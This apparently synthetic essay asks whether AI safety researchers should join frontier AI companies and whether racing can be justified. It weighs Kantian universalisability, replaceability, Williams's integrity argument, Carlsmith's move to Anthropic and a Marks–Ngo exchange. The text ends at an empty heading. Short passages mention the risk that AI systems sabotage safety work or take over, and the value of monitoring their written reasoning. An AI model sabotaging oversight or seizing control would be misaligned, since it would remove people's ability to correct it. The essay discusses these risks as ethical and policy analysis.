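# Universalisability and the choices of AI safety researchers: joining AI companies, reducing harm from inside, and racing as the careful actor

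## Kant's test of universal law and the two choices it is applied to

People who work on AI safety try to prevent advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, which some of them think could include human extinction. They disagree about two choices. The first is whether a safety researcher should take a job at a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) if the researcher believes that its work could be catastrophic but that a worried person on the inside could make it less so. The second is whether a company should race to stay ahead. Its leaders may say that they would rather everyone went slower, but that rivals who care less will not slow down, and that it is better for a careful company to lead than a careless one. Scott Alexander's essay *What Deontological Bars?* describes the resulting dispute, in which some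 people want to help the least irresponsible companies win, others want to pause or ban the research, and each side is a little nervous that the other is breaking a moral rule.

The job in question is normally in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Capabilities research aims to make the systems more able. People in the field disagree about where one stops and the other starts. For example, training a model to follow instructions brings it closer to what its developers intend, but also makes it something customers will pay for, which helps fund the next, more capable model. So a researcher who resolves to do only alignment work still has to ask what that work contributes to.

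Both choices rest on comparing what happens if the person or company goes ahead with what happens if they hold back. An old objection to such reasoning is to ask "what if everyone did the same?", and Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) gave this objection its most famous philosophical form. A principle is universalisable, in the sense derived from Kant, if everyone in the relevant position could act on it and the person considering it could will that they do. The objection clearly has some force here, because many researchers could make the same argument, and every racing company could call itself the careful one. Whether it is a good objection depends on which of at least four things the question means.

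### Constraints and goals

Kant belongs to the tradition called deontology, from the Greek for duty. Its main opponent is consequentialism, the view that a choice should be judged by the states of affairs it brings about. Deontologists instead judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm, and the most familiar kind of deontologist holds that some choices are wrong however well they turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the split with a surgeon who has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If nothing else is at stake, a simple consequentialist has to tell the surgeon to kill the healthy patient, while a deontologist tells the surgeon not to.

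A consequentialist and a deontologist can agree on how bad killing is and still disagree about when it is permitted. A consequentialist who thinks killings are the worst thing in the world would treat "no killing" as a goal, and would kill once if that stopped someone else from killing twice. A deontologist treats it as a constraint that each person must obey, without giving anyone the job of maximising how often people obey it. In *Deontological ethics*, McNaughton and Rawling (2011) reserve the word "constraint" for restrictions that may require a person not to do the most good, and that do not stem from special relationships to others. People in AI safety usually call a constraint a "deontological bar".

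Critics find constraints paradoxical because they forbid one violation even when it would prevent two, and two are presumably worse. A common reply is that the duty is personal to each agent, who cannot justify doing wrong by pointing to the wrongs by others that this would prevent. Deontologists also disagree about how firm constraints are. Roman Catholic moral theology, as McNaughton and Rawling note, has traditionally forbidden all intentional killing of innocent people, while other deontologists allow a constraint to be broken if that is the only way to avoid catastrophe. This exception is important for AI because the safety researcher and the racing company both say they are avoiding a catastrophe.

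People who think in consequentialist terms tend to take "lying is wrong" to mean that lies have bad effects. *Deontology for Consequentialists*, an essay written for such people, explains that consequentialists look at what happens after an act, while deontologists look at facts in place before or during it, such as a promise, the kind of act it is, or what the agent knows or intends. The essay also lists counterfactuals, such as what would happen if others did similar things more often than they actually do. Kant's test belongs in this last group because it concerns an imagined world, and a person can apply it without believing that others will follow.

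### The Formula of Universal Law

Kant's test applies to a maxim, which he defines in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* as the subjective principle on which a person acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the form: I will do A in circumstances C in order to bring about E. The researcher's maxim might be: I will take a safety job (A) at a company whose work I think could be catastrophic (C) in order to make the catastrophe less likely (E). A well-known difficulty with the test is that describing the same decision more broadly or more narrowly can change the result.

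Kant's rule is to act only on a maxim that one can "at the same time will that it become a universal law". He then gives a version that is easier to use, which is to act as if one's own will were about to make the maxim a law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, breaks the test into four steps.

1. State the maxim, with its action, circumstances and purpose.
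2. Imagine it as a law of nature, so that every rational agent in those circumstances acts this way of necessity.
3. Check whether one can even conceive of acting on the maxim in such a world. If not, the maxim suffers from a contradiction in conception, and there is a perfect duty not to act on it, one that bends to no inclination.
4. If one can conceive of it, check whether one could rationally will to act on the maxim in that world. If not, there is a contradiction in the will, and with it an imperfect duty, which requires people to take up some end but leaves them latitude about when and how much.

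Kant's example of a contradiction in conception is a man who needs money and knows that he will never be able to repay a loan, but also knows that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay it. His maxim is to borrow and promise repayment whenever he thinks he is short of money, although he knows he will never repay. If everyone in that position did this as a law of nature, no one would believe such promises, and people would laugh at them, Kant writes, as "vain pretense". The man is therefore trying to picture himself using a practice in a world where it cannot exist. The contradiction is between his maxim and its universal version, not within the maxim itself.

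Kant illustrates the contradiction in the will with a man who is doing well and sees others struggling. The man thinks their struggles are no concern of his, so he will neither take anything from them nor give them anything. Kant grants that humanity could survive if everyone lived this way. It might even do better than it does now, when people talk about benevolence but cheat one another whenever they can. But the man cannot will such a world, because he might need other people's help, and by willing that world he would have given up all hope of getting it. So he has to help sometimes and to some extent, though this duty does not specify whom he must help or how often.

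Kant also says that people who break a duty want the opposite of their maxim to remain a law for everyone, but make an exception for themselves, perhaps only this once. He adds that such exceptions seem to us insignificant and forced upon us. Racing companies describe their position in uncomfortably similar terms when they present racing as forced upon them. But Kant was thinking of people who give in to their inclinations, and a company that sincerely fears a worse rival has a stronger defence than they do.

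According to a translator's note to Kant's text, universalisability can rule out particular maxims but cannot establish positive duties, except the duty to help others. In his later *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant derives his other ethical duties from a different formula, which tells us to treat humanity as an end in itself. So if a researcher's maxim passes the test, it shows that taking the job is permissible, but not whether it is a good idea.

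### What counts as a contradiction

Kant's wording allows several interpretations of the contradiction. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, sorted them into three kinds and argued for one.

On the logical reading, the universalised action becomes inconceivable. This works well for the lying promise, because promising is a convention and would cease to exist if everybody abused it. It works badly for violence. Another Kant scholar, Paul Dietrichson, had considered a mother whose maxim is to kill any baby of hers that weighs under six pounds. Korsgaard thinks a proper maxim must include a reason, so she changes the case to killing babies that cry more than average at night, in order to get enough sleep. Either way, a world in which all parents behave like this is conceivable, because killing remains possible however many people do it. Dietrichson proposed using the contradiction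 in the will to rule out the mother's maxim instead, but in the *Groundwork* that test produces only the looser kind of duty, and the duty not to kill a child is strict.

The teleological reading appeals to natural purposes. Kant himself argues this way about suicide. He says that self-love has the function of preserving life, so a nature in which self-love led people to end their lives would contradict itself. Korsgaard replies that the person contemplating suicide need not care whether the instinct works properly, because nothing in that person's plan depends on it. H. J. Paton had a subtler version, in which the maxim has to fit into a systematic harmony of human purposes, but he had to assume that this harmony requires promises, and a critic need not accept that assumption.

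Korsgaard prefers the practical reading, on which a maxim is contradictory if it would defeat its own purpose when everyone acted on it. The test is to suppose that the proposed action is the standard way of getting what one wants, and check whether it would still work. The borrower wants cash, but lenders would not lend in a world where false promising was the standard way to get it. He therefore wills an end together with a world in which his means cannot achieve it. Kant had already said that whoever rationally wills an end also wills the indispensable means within their power, so this is a contradiction in Kant's own sense, which Korsgaard regards as nearly decisive in favour of the practical reading. The actions that fail the test are those that work only because most people do not do them. Cheating on an entrance examination fails, for example, because the school would stop using the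 examination if every applicant cheated.

The same idea covers both tests. In the case of the lying promise, the defeated purpose is one the man happens to have, which is getting out of financial trouble. In the case of the refusal to help, it is a purpose he necessarily has as a rational agent; *About the Groundwork* identifies it as his own well-being or happiness. The practical reading also rules out some acts of violence. Korsgaard imagines someone who is second in line for a job and considers murdering the front-runner. If that were the normal way of getting jobs, whoever wanted this one next would murder its new holder. Someone who wants a job also wants to keep it, and has to be alive to do so.

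Hegel and his follower F. H. Bradley thought that such a test would condemn good conduct along with bad. If everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor left to help, so the maxim "help the poor" would seem to fail the test. On the practical reading this objection fails, because the purpose of the maxim is to relieve poverty, and a world without poverty achieves that in a better way. The same reply applies to AI safety researchers, whose jobs presuppose dangerous AI much as charity presupposes poverty. If universal adoption of a researcher's maxim made the job unnecessary, that would not count against the maxim.

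The practical reading suits the two AI choices better than its competitors, so "contradiction" is used in that sense from here on. Each choice has a declared purpose, a lower chance of catastrophe, so we can check whether the choice would still serve that purpose if everyone similarly placed acted the same way. Korsgaard points out that this reading has trouble with someone who kills out of hatred, because they get what they wanted even if everyone else does likewise. She also finds Kant's theory least helpful, and least plausible, where other people have already brought evil into the situation. Her examples are his notorious positions that one may not lie to a murderer about where the victim is hiding, and that there is never a right to revolution. A company that races because others are racing is at least claiming to be in such a situation, and so is a researcher who joins because the company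 will go ahead regardless.

### Four ways of asking "what if everyone did that?"

John Stuart Mill thought that Kant's test came down to consequences. He believed Kant had shown only that nobody would choose the results of everyone adopting an immoral rule. Korsgaard answers that this reading makes Kant's argument circular, because it builds a concern for good outcomes into the definition of a rational person, when Kant had set out to prove the link between being rational and being moral. Mill's version and Kant's test can also give different results. A world without personal loans might be quite pleasant, but the borrower's maxim still fails Kant's test because he could not borrow in that world.

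The test that Mill had in mind is closer to the generalisation argument, which Marcus Singer developed in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961). As Lucey summarises it in *The Generalization Argument Defended* (2015), the argument concludes that if the results of everyone doing something would be disastrous, no one ought to do it without an adequate justification. Only the size of the disaster matters, regardless of the agent's purpose. Singer placed four restrictions on the argument. David Keyt offered three counterexamples in 1963, but Lucey maintains that each overlooks the force of those restrictions. One restriction concerns arguments that can be inverted, because it would also be disastrous if no one did the thing in question. If everyone farmed there would be no doctors, but if no one farmed there would be no food, so the first result doesn't show that farming is wrong. Most career choices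 are like this. "What if every safety researcher went to work at an AI company?" is a weak objection until somebody has also considered what would happen if none did.

Rule consequentialists apply the question to moral codes rather than acts. In Brad Hooker's version, which *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* discusses at length, an act is wrong if it breaks the code that would do the most expected good if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalised it, taking into account the burden of teaching it. Hooker takes the overwhelming majority to be 90 per cent. He avoids 100 because a code needs rules for dealing with people who reject it, and if there were no such people, those rules would take effort to teach and do no good. Unlike Kant, he therefore allows for some rule-breaking from the start. The exact figure is hard to defend, and Hooker has said in print that it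 worries him. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* makes the more basic objection that someone who asks "what if everyone did that?" is not asking how an educational programme would affect the next generation.

That leaves correlated choice. A person's choice is correlated with other people's if it gives evidence about what similar people will choose, whether or not it causes them to. In the textbook case, a woman, Aomame, and her psychological twin are in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get $5 each, and if both defect they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theorists, who count only what an act brings about, advise her to defect, because she can't affect the twin's choice and defecting pays more whatever the twin does. Evidential decision theorists treat her choice as evidence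 about the twin's. If p is the probability that the twin chooses as she does, cooperating pays 5p dollars on average, and defecting pays p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 9p. Cooperating therefore pays more on average when p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. She can reason this way without any moral motive, and even if the twin is not exactly like her.

Evidence alone can mislead. Suppose that people who take vitamins get less kidney disease, but only because one genetic predisposition causes both the good health and the habit of taking vitamins. Someone who decides by this evidence alone will buy vitamins that do nothing. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* therefore builds on functional decision theory, in which an agent considers what would happen if her way of deciding, wherever it is used, produced one choice or another. Under this theory, Aomame still cooperates and nobody buys the vitamins.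 It remains unclear how alike two people's reasoning must be before one person's choice counts as the choice of both. The theory's supporters have not worked out the technical details, and the paper leaves the required degree of similarity to the moral judgement of whoever uses the theory.

The paper's example of a voter, with a detail or two added, distinguishes all four tests. Molly thinks Stephen would make the better president, but getting to the polls is a nuisance and her vote will almost certainly not decide the election. Suppose she is also sure that Stephen's other supporters will turn out.

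Suppose a supporter of Stephen, the better candidate, already knows what his other supporters will do and is deciding whether to vote. The generalisation argument says she ought to vote unless she has a good excuse, because Stephen would lose if all his supporters stayed at home. Under Kant's test, the answer depends on her purpose. If she only wants to keep the afternoon free, she could still do so if everyone abstained, so there is no contradiction in conception, though there may be one in the will. If she wants to get Stephen elected without voting herself, her maxim defeats itself because it relies on other people not doing as she does. A rule consequentialist would ask which rule about voting is worth teaching, and might accept one that excuses people when enough others are sure to vote. An evidential theorist of correlated choice would tell her to stay at home, since her decision gives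 her no further evidence about what the others will do. If she were unsure of them, the same theorist might tell her to vote. On the functional version, she votes even though she is sure, provided enough of the other supporters decide in the way she does.

When someone tells a safety researcher that a choice "doesn't universalise", the researcher can fairly ask which of these they mean. Some of the confusion comes from the word itself, because R. M. Hare used "universalisability" for a much weaker principle, that what is right for one person is right for anyone relevantly similar in similar circumstances. Even someone who judges choices only by their consequences can accept that principle.

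The question matters more in AI safety than in most professions. The field is small compared with the AI industry, which by Alexander's account has tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Many safety researchers know one another and have read the same essays, and many give the same reason for taking the same jobs. For most people "everyone in my position" is a figure of speech, but a safety researcher with an offer from a frontier company could probably name a fair number of the people in that position. Suppose fifty such researchers accept, each reasoning that one more careful person inside will do some good and that one more employee will hardly speed the company up. Each may be right about the effect of a single hire, but none has yet estimated how fifty capable and well-regarded recruits would affect the company's pace, its reputation and its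 next round of hiring.

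## The case for judging a job by the difference one makes

Most people who got a job offer like this would start with marginal reasoning, which means asking how the world would differ if they alone chose otherwise. The researcher compares taking the job with turning it down, predicts how everyone else would respond to each choice, and picks whichever leaves less risk. Taking the job can pass this test even at a company that increases risk overall. An inspector at a badly run chemical plant, for example, may prevent accidents even if the town would be safer without the plant. A researcher can think the same about a frontier AI company, and the joint effect of fifty recruits is then irrelevant unless one person's decision affects the other forty-nine.

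### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gave an unusually candid account of how he decided to join an AI company. He had spent nearly seven years studying the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, and was leaving to help write the document that describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave.

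Carlsmith agrees with much of what Anthropic's critics say. He puts a "double-digit" probability on advanced AI destroying humanity's future, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause that or play an important part in it. In his view, no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He spent much of a year working out the most promising plan he knows of, and it depends on either luck or weaker AIs solving the problem in time. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI currently justify the risk. The only defence of building it that he finds viable is that someone else may do so anyway, and he would prefer enforceable limits on everyone until the science is much better. He says a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, take this risk. But he doesn't think it follows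 that Anthropic should shut down on its own, or that worried people should refuse to work there.

He argues that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and that he could be right to work there even if it doesn't. The good comes from work that a frontier company is well placed to do, such as studying alignment on the most capable models and sharing the results, demonstrating dangerous behaviour, setting industry norms, and lobbying for the right regulations or pauses. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do this work, and that the good outweighs what the company adds to the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

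That last thought experiment is less reliable than it sounds, as Carlsmith more or less admits in his footnotes. He points out that one has to imagine what all of Anthropic's current staff would otherwise be doing, and some might be doing useful safety work elsewhere. He is also wary of any story in which Anthropic does good but cripples its own business in the process. He judges the company "net positive in expectation", though he is less sure of this than he would like.

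But he says the company's overall effect is not "a decisive crux" for him, provided his own work there would be good. Carlsmith explains in a footnote that, to a first approximation, new employees should expect to strengthen whatever direction the institution is already going in, so someone who joins a harmful institution should expect to do harm. Particular work can still push the other way, though anyone who thinks theirs does should look at the details and adjust for bias, uncertainty and "time-worn heuristics". Even then, he says, the job might break a deontological constraint, and it might look worse to someone who took account of how their choice correlates with other people's.

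Carlsmith doesn't try to settle either question. He reports a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies are right to be there, and names Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic. He concludes only that a company's harmfulness is not enough, by itself, to show that nobody should work there. An intuition about a few respected colleagues would be weak support for a general policy, but his narrower conclusion seems right, and it means each job has to be justified individually. If employees normally strengthen whatever the company is doing, a researcher who expects to be an exception needs a reason specific to the role.

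### An example with numbers

Suppose two companies, A and B, are racing to build superintelligence. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if A builds it first and 30 per cent if B does. A has a 40 per cent chance of being first, and a researcher who joins A would raise that to 41 per cent.

- If the researcher stays away, the total risk is 0.40 × 15% + 0.60 × 30% = 24%.
- If the researcher joins A, it is 0.41 × 15% + 0.59 × 30% = 23.85%.

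If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, reducing its probability by only 0.15 percentage points would save about twelve million lives on average. Hardly any other job comes close to that, so people who accept numbers of this kind find the argument very hard to resist.

The example has so far ignored speed. Another capable employee probably brings superintelligence forward a little, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. If this adds more than 0.15 percentage points of risk, the researcher has made catastrophe more likely by joining. Suppose that losing a month of preparation adds one percentage point. Then losing four or five days adds 0.15 points, and a researcher who brings superintelligence forward by a week has done more harm than good.

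The example has also treated the researcher as an ordinary employee, but a safety researcher hopes to make A's system less dangerous. If the researcher's work cuts the risk from A's system from 15 to 14.9 per cent, the total risk falls by a further 0.041 points, since the improvement only matters in the 41 per cent of cases where A wins. If B adopts the same findings and gets the same improvement, the total falls by 0.1 points. That gain doesn't depend on who wins, so a researcher whose work helps every developer has less need to believe that A is the better company.

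Nobody can measure most of these inputs, and even estimates of the overall risk are guesses. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 20 per cent, and that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which may not mean extinction. The example depends on the gap between the two companies' risks, which none of these estimates measures. If the gap were five points instead of fifteen, the gain from joining would be 0.05 points, and a day and a half of acceleration would cancel it. The gap also shrinks if being first matters less than the example assumes, because B could build its own system a few months later.

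The effect of one hire on the race is also hard to estimate. A full percentage point per hire is a lot. If fifty recruits each added one, A's chance of winning would rise from 40 to 90 per cent, which is implausible for fifty people in an industry of tens of thousands. People also disagree about whether speeding up AI is bad. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), published by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, describes the worry about a "hardware overhang". If AI developers slow down now while the world's stock of computing power keeps growing, progress might later come in a faster and more dangerous burst. Someone who believes this could count a little acceleration today as a benefit.

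The researcher also needs to know what else they would do. Suppose a job with an outside group that tests AI models would cut the risk by 0.2 points. The job at A, though good in itself, would then cut it by 0.05 points less than the best option. Carlsmith says much of his own uncertainty is about this comparison, but he declines to explain his thinking on it, so the essay leaves out one of the estimates a reader would most want to check. He does discuss efforts to restrain AI development, so one reader was a little unfair to complain that he had ignored the obvious alternative of working against the companies, for instance by campaigning for an international treaty. He replies that restraint mostly gives safety researchers more time for work that somebody has to do, and that insiders can help to bring restraint about by sharing evidence of danger. He doesn't say how much good he could have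 done as a full-time campaigner.

A few days either way can reverse the answer, which could be taken as a reason to dismiss the sums. A defender of marginal reasoning would reply that turning down the job is uncertain for the same reasons. Outside work can also backfire, and a researcher who stays away because they can't tell whether joining would help or harm has still made a choice that may lead to deaths. Two people who disagree about a job can at least use the sums to find out where they differ. Someone who already has an offer may not be able to estimate these quantities fairly, but that is a separate problem.

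### Marks on alignment work that also sells

The harm that critics stress most is that safety researchers speed up AI development. Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers had done so much to advance AI over the previous decade that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research had lost most of its meaning. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (finding ways to supervise AI systems whose work people struggle to check), replied in the comments.

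Marks accepts many of Ngo's examples but denies that they settle the matter. He thinks it "basically inevitable" that progress on alignment will make AI more commercially valuable, because many of the most visible faults of AI products are failures of alignment. A model that misreports its work, for example, is both a worse product and less safe. If every useful advance in alignment has this side effect, the side effect alone can't show that a particular advance was a mistake. One has to weigh it against the benefit, and Marks complains that Ngo merely assumes the benefit is close to zero.

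The benefits Marks lists are mainly ways things could have been worse. He says AI systems as capable as today's could do a great deal of damage, but mostly refrain from it. They write out something like their reasoning as they work, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for tasks where success is hard to verify, including investigating other AIs. Ngo agrees that much has gone better than people expected, but thinks most of it was luck. Marks concedes that luck played a large part. He also gives up a defence that earlier researchers had based on overhangs, because in retrospect he finds those arguments bad or half-baked. Without an overhang, it is harder to count acceleration as anything but a harm in the sums above.

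Marks envisions a sequence of AI systems, each of which helps people make the next one safe. This can work only if no system takes over and each is willing and able to help with its successor. If the plan has any chance of succeeding, making the next generation slightly less inclined to sabotage safety work, or slightly better at doing it, is worth a lot. Ngo objects that nobody can reliably tell how close a system is to taking over, so a company could keep believing the plan was working until it failed.

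Ngo also compared the situation to the years before the First World War, when each power had sensible-sounding reasons for arming itself. Marks answered that this counts mostly against people who want their preferred company to win, which he said isn't his main purpose. He offered two other comparisons. A wartime medic may wish the war would stop and still think it good to take part in ways that reduce suffering. A weapons-targeting engineer may hope to spare civilians while knowing that more accurate weapons will also make the army more effective.

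Marks rightly calls the engineer the more contentious example and the one closer to AI. The medic sends some soldiers back to the front but does not improve the guns. The engineer's more accurate weapons both spare civilians and win battles, and Marks sees the same double effect in alignment work. A commander with more accurate weapons may also use them more often. Another commenter under Ngo's post argued similarly that a company unable to align a model cannot deploy it, and so struggles to pay for the next one. Ngo liked the comparison with the engineer but extended it. In his version, people who had set out to prevent the war inspired the weapons programmes, joined them, and built weapons so precise that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed.

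Marks checks his own motives by asking how he would feel if his research were public. If he would be glad for every developer to have it, he was probably not doing it mainly to put Anthropic ahead. In the two-company example, this corresponds to lowering the risk from both A's and B's systems without relying on A to win. He can't use the test to find out whether the work speeds up the race, because publication would spread the commercial benefit along with the safety benefit. He also admits that he publishes less than he used to, and that this may be a bad sign. Some of the unpublished work is routine or tied up with company secrets. Some makes models more valuable, and to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about winning or worry about speeding up competitors.

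Marks thinks it very unlikely that a person trying to improve the world should work on accelerating their favourite AI company. The better options he lists include safety teams at the companies, outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. He finds it "plausible" that researchers on the companies' safety teams should leave for the outside groups, and would decide this case by case. Another commenter went further, saying that most technical staff at Anthropic would do much more good with an independent or government evaluator. Marks is also unimpressed by the idea of joining a company to influence it politically, because Anthropic already has many employees who care about safety and he expects employees everywhere to lose influence as AI takes over more of the research. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* similarly warns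 people at frontier companies that their influence "may disappear soon", and gives examples of some who left OpenAI for outside work.

### Replaceability

"If I don't do it, someone else will" is probably the most common form of marginal reasoning about jobs. A person is replaceable to the degree that someone else would do the same work if that person turned it down. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) gives the example of Sophie, who could save ten lives a week working for a charity. If she declined, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who would save nine. Sophie's real contribution is therefore one life a week, even though she saves ten people herself.

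The same subtraction applies to harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company so that she can give away most of her salary. MacAskill argues that her donations make some people better off and that she makes nobody worse off, provided she causes no more pollution than her replacement would have. He cites Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

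The argument is weaker for a safety researcher than people tend to think. Sophie's donations are separate from her work, and her replacement would probably not have made them. But a safety researcher's good and harm come from the same job, and a replacement would do some of each. Suppose the job does 10 units of good and 12 of harm, and the next candidate would do 90 per cent as much of both. By taking it, the researcher adds 1 unit of good and 1.2 of harm, which is still harmful on balance. Now suppose the next candidate cares less about safety and would do only 6 units of good, with the same 12 of harm. The researcher then adds 4 units of good and no harm. So being replaceable doesn't justify taking a harmful job unless the replacement would have produced a worse balance of good and harm.

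Someone who turns down a job may also not be fully replaced. 80,000 Hours once used replaceability as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs, but later apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for oversimplifying the idea. The employer might find nobody else suitable at that salary and leave the post empty. The person who gets the offer is usually the best candidate, and may be much better than the runner-up. Nobody knows how much to discount a job's harm or good for replaceability, so nobody can assume that the discount cancels it out. A very harmful job could still do a great deal of harm after a 50 per cent discount.

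A researcher who joins a frontier company displaces another candidate, who might then take a post at an outside evaluator and displace someone there, and so on down a chain. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the "Iteration Effect". To find out what difference the researcher made, one would have to add up the changes at every step, including those in organisations the researcher has never heard of.

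The simple view that a recruit only replaces another candidate fits frontier companies especially badly. 80,000 Hours observes that their high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent, so a new recruit probably adds to the work that gets done. If that work is harmful, a recruit who is better at it than the next candidate does more harm. But a shortage of good safety researchers would also make the good they do harder to replace. In a review it last revised substantially in August 2024, 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance even when it speeds up AI, while the great majority of other roles at these companies mainly speed it up.

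Replaceability also affects which safety work is worth doing. Marks says that companies can often reassign staff with no special interest in safety to alignment work that improves their products. A safety researcher who does this work may add little that the company wouldn't have got anyway, while freeing a colleague to work on capabilities. The researcher is likely to make more difference on problems that customers don't notice, which might otherwise get no attention. Marks still thinks safety researchers should spend some time on real products to learn how to put safety measures into practice.

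Bernard Williams challenged this way of thinking with the well-known case of George, who can take a job making chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue it with far more zeal. Williams held that George still has a strong moral reason to refuse, because the work conflicts with his deepest commitments. MacAskill grants this for the sake of argument, but adds that people can be mistaken about what their commitments require. A climate campaigner may hate the thought of working for an oil company only because such companies damage the climate. If working for one and donating the salary would do more for the climate, integrity requires the campaigner to drop the aversion. A safety researcher could reason the same way about a frontier company if their only objection to working there is the risk of catastrophe. This argument will not persuade people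 who think that taking part would be wrong in itself.

### What joining costs

Carlsmith lists several downsides of joining that a simple estimate of one's research output would miss. One is that people may take his arrival as an endorsement of the company and trust it more than they should. He wrote the essay partly to prevent this. In it he says that he worries much more about misalignment than a typical Anthropic employee does, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation. He accepts that his choice sends some signal, since he would feel less comfortable at some of Anthropic's competitors. The essay can only partly prevent misplaced trust, because many more people will hear that he joined than will read his reservations.

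Carlsmith was also used to writing freely about AI. Before joining Anthropic, he agreed with the company that he would need approval only for writing about his work there, and could otherwise publish as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He still expects confidential information, social pressure and lack of time to make writing somewhat harder, and says that being unable to write what he wants would be a strong reason to leave. Such arrangements depend on the company's good faith. According to 80,000 Hours, until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to promise not to criticise it or mention the promise. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic also used to have secret agreements of this kind, but has stopped using and enforcing them.

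Another risk is that the job will change Carlsmith's mind for bad reasons. He had already set out his main views in public, and he plans to keep talking to people who disagree with the company. He won't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right. MacAskill had recommended that people who fear being corrupted declare their intentions publicly, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing. Carlsmith does something similar when he writes that if he comes to think joining was wrong, he hopes to admit the mistake and leave.

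Carlsmith's answer about money is less satisfying. He intends to live so that he could afford to leave Anthropic, or to see his shares in it lose their value. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong asked why he was comfortable taking shares at all, since if his job is to help evaluate how Claude should behave, he might one day conclude that the next model is unsafe to train or release, and he would stand to lose a lot of money by saying so. Carlsmith recognises that some risk of distortion remains, and adds in a footnote that people with influence over a company's safety decisions are in an especially direct position to trade safety against the value of their shares.

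The last cost is that Anthropic already employs too large a share of the people who work on AI safety. This can encourage groupthink, make people in the field reluctant to criticise the company, and leave too much depending on one organisation. Carlsmith replies that his particular opportunity at Anthropic is better than his options elsewhere, and that having colleagues with similar concerns has advantages. Beyond that, he says he is "mostly just biting the bullet". An estimate of one recruit's marginal effect will make this cost look small, because each recruit adds only slightly to the concentration.

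## The case that some work is barred whatever good it does

Someone could accept every estimate in the case for joining an AI company and still refuse the job, because they think it is wrong to take part in a gravely wrong enterprise even if their presence improves it. People defend this view on several grounds, which are easy to confuse but can be accepted or rejected separately. The company may be imposing a deadly risk on people who never agreed to it. The employee may share in a wrong that many people commit together, betray their own convictions, or lend the company approval it doesn't deserve.

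### George, Jim and integrity

The short version of Bernard Williams's story about George, a chemist reluctant to work on weapons, understates his reasons for taking the job. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), George has a new doctorate and poor health, and he can't find work. His wife has to work instead, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post at a weapons laboratory. The older man isn't keen on the research either, but he points out that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on with someone keener in the post.

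Williams pairs George's case with that of Jim, who arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free; otherwise the soldiers will shoot all twenty.

Utilitarians, who are consequentialists concerned with total well-being, have to say that George should take the job and Jim should shoot, and that, unless there are special factors, both answers are obvious. Williams thinks many people would wonder whether this could be the right answer for George, and whether it is obvious for Jim even if it is right. He complains that utilitarians leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what other people do.

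The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) warns against reading the two stories as counterexamples to utilitarianism. Williams supposed, a little grudgingly, that the utilitarian was right about Jim. He also thought it might be "a mark of sense" to believe that no type of action is forbidden in every case, whatever the consequences. He used "integrity" to mean something close to wholeness, in which a person's actions come from their own projects and convictions. A utilitarian has to set these aside whenever doing so would produce more good overall. Including George's distress in the calculation wouldn't solve this, because someone who treats their deepest convictions as one more factor to weigh has already conceded the argument.

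So Williams gives only limited support to a bar on AI work. A researcher who refuses can use his argument to answer the charge of having miscalculated the consequences, but not to tell a colleague to refuse as well. George's situation is also different, because he opposes the research he would be doing and can at best do it with less zeal, whereas a safety researcher usually believes in their own work and objects to what the company does around it. For Carlsmith, joining might express his convictions just as well as refusing would.

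Williams also considers whether George's choice could matter as a precedent. He thinks not, because George's situation isn't public enough and other chemists have probably made up their minds. Both assumptions are doubtful for a well-known researcher in a small field. Williams adds that if an act is the best one in its circumstances and people do harm by copying it, they have misread the example, because their circumstances must be different. A researcher who takes an unusual role at an AI company should probably expect some people to make this mistake, remembering who joined but not what the role was.

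### Glover on "someone else will do it"

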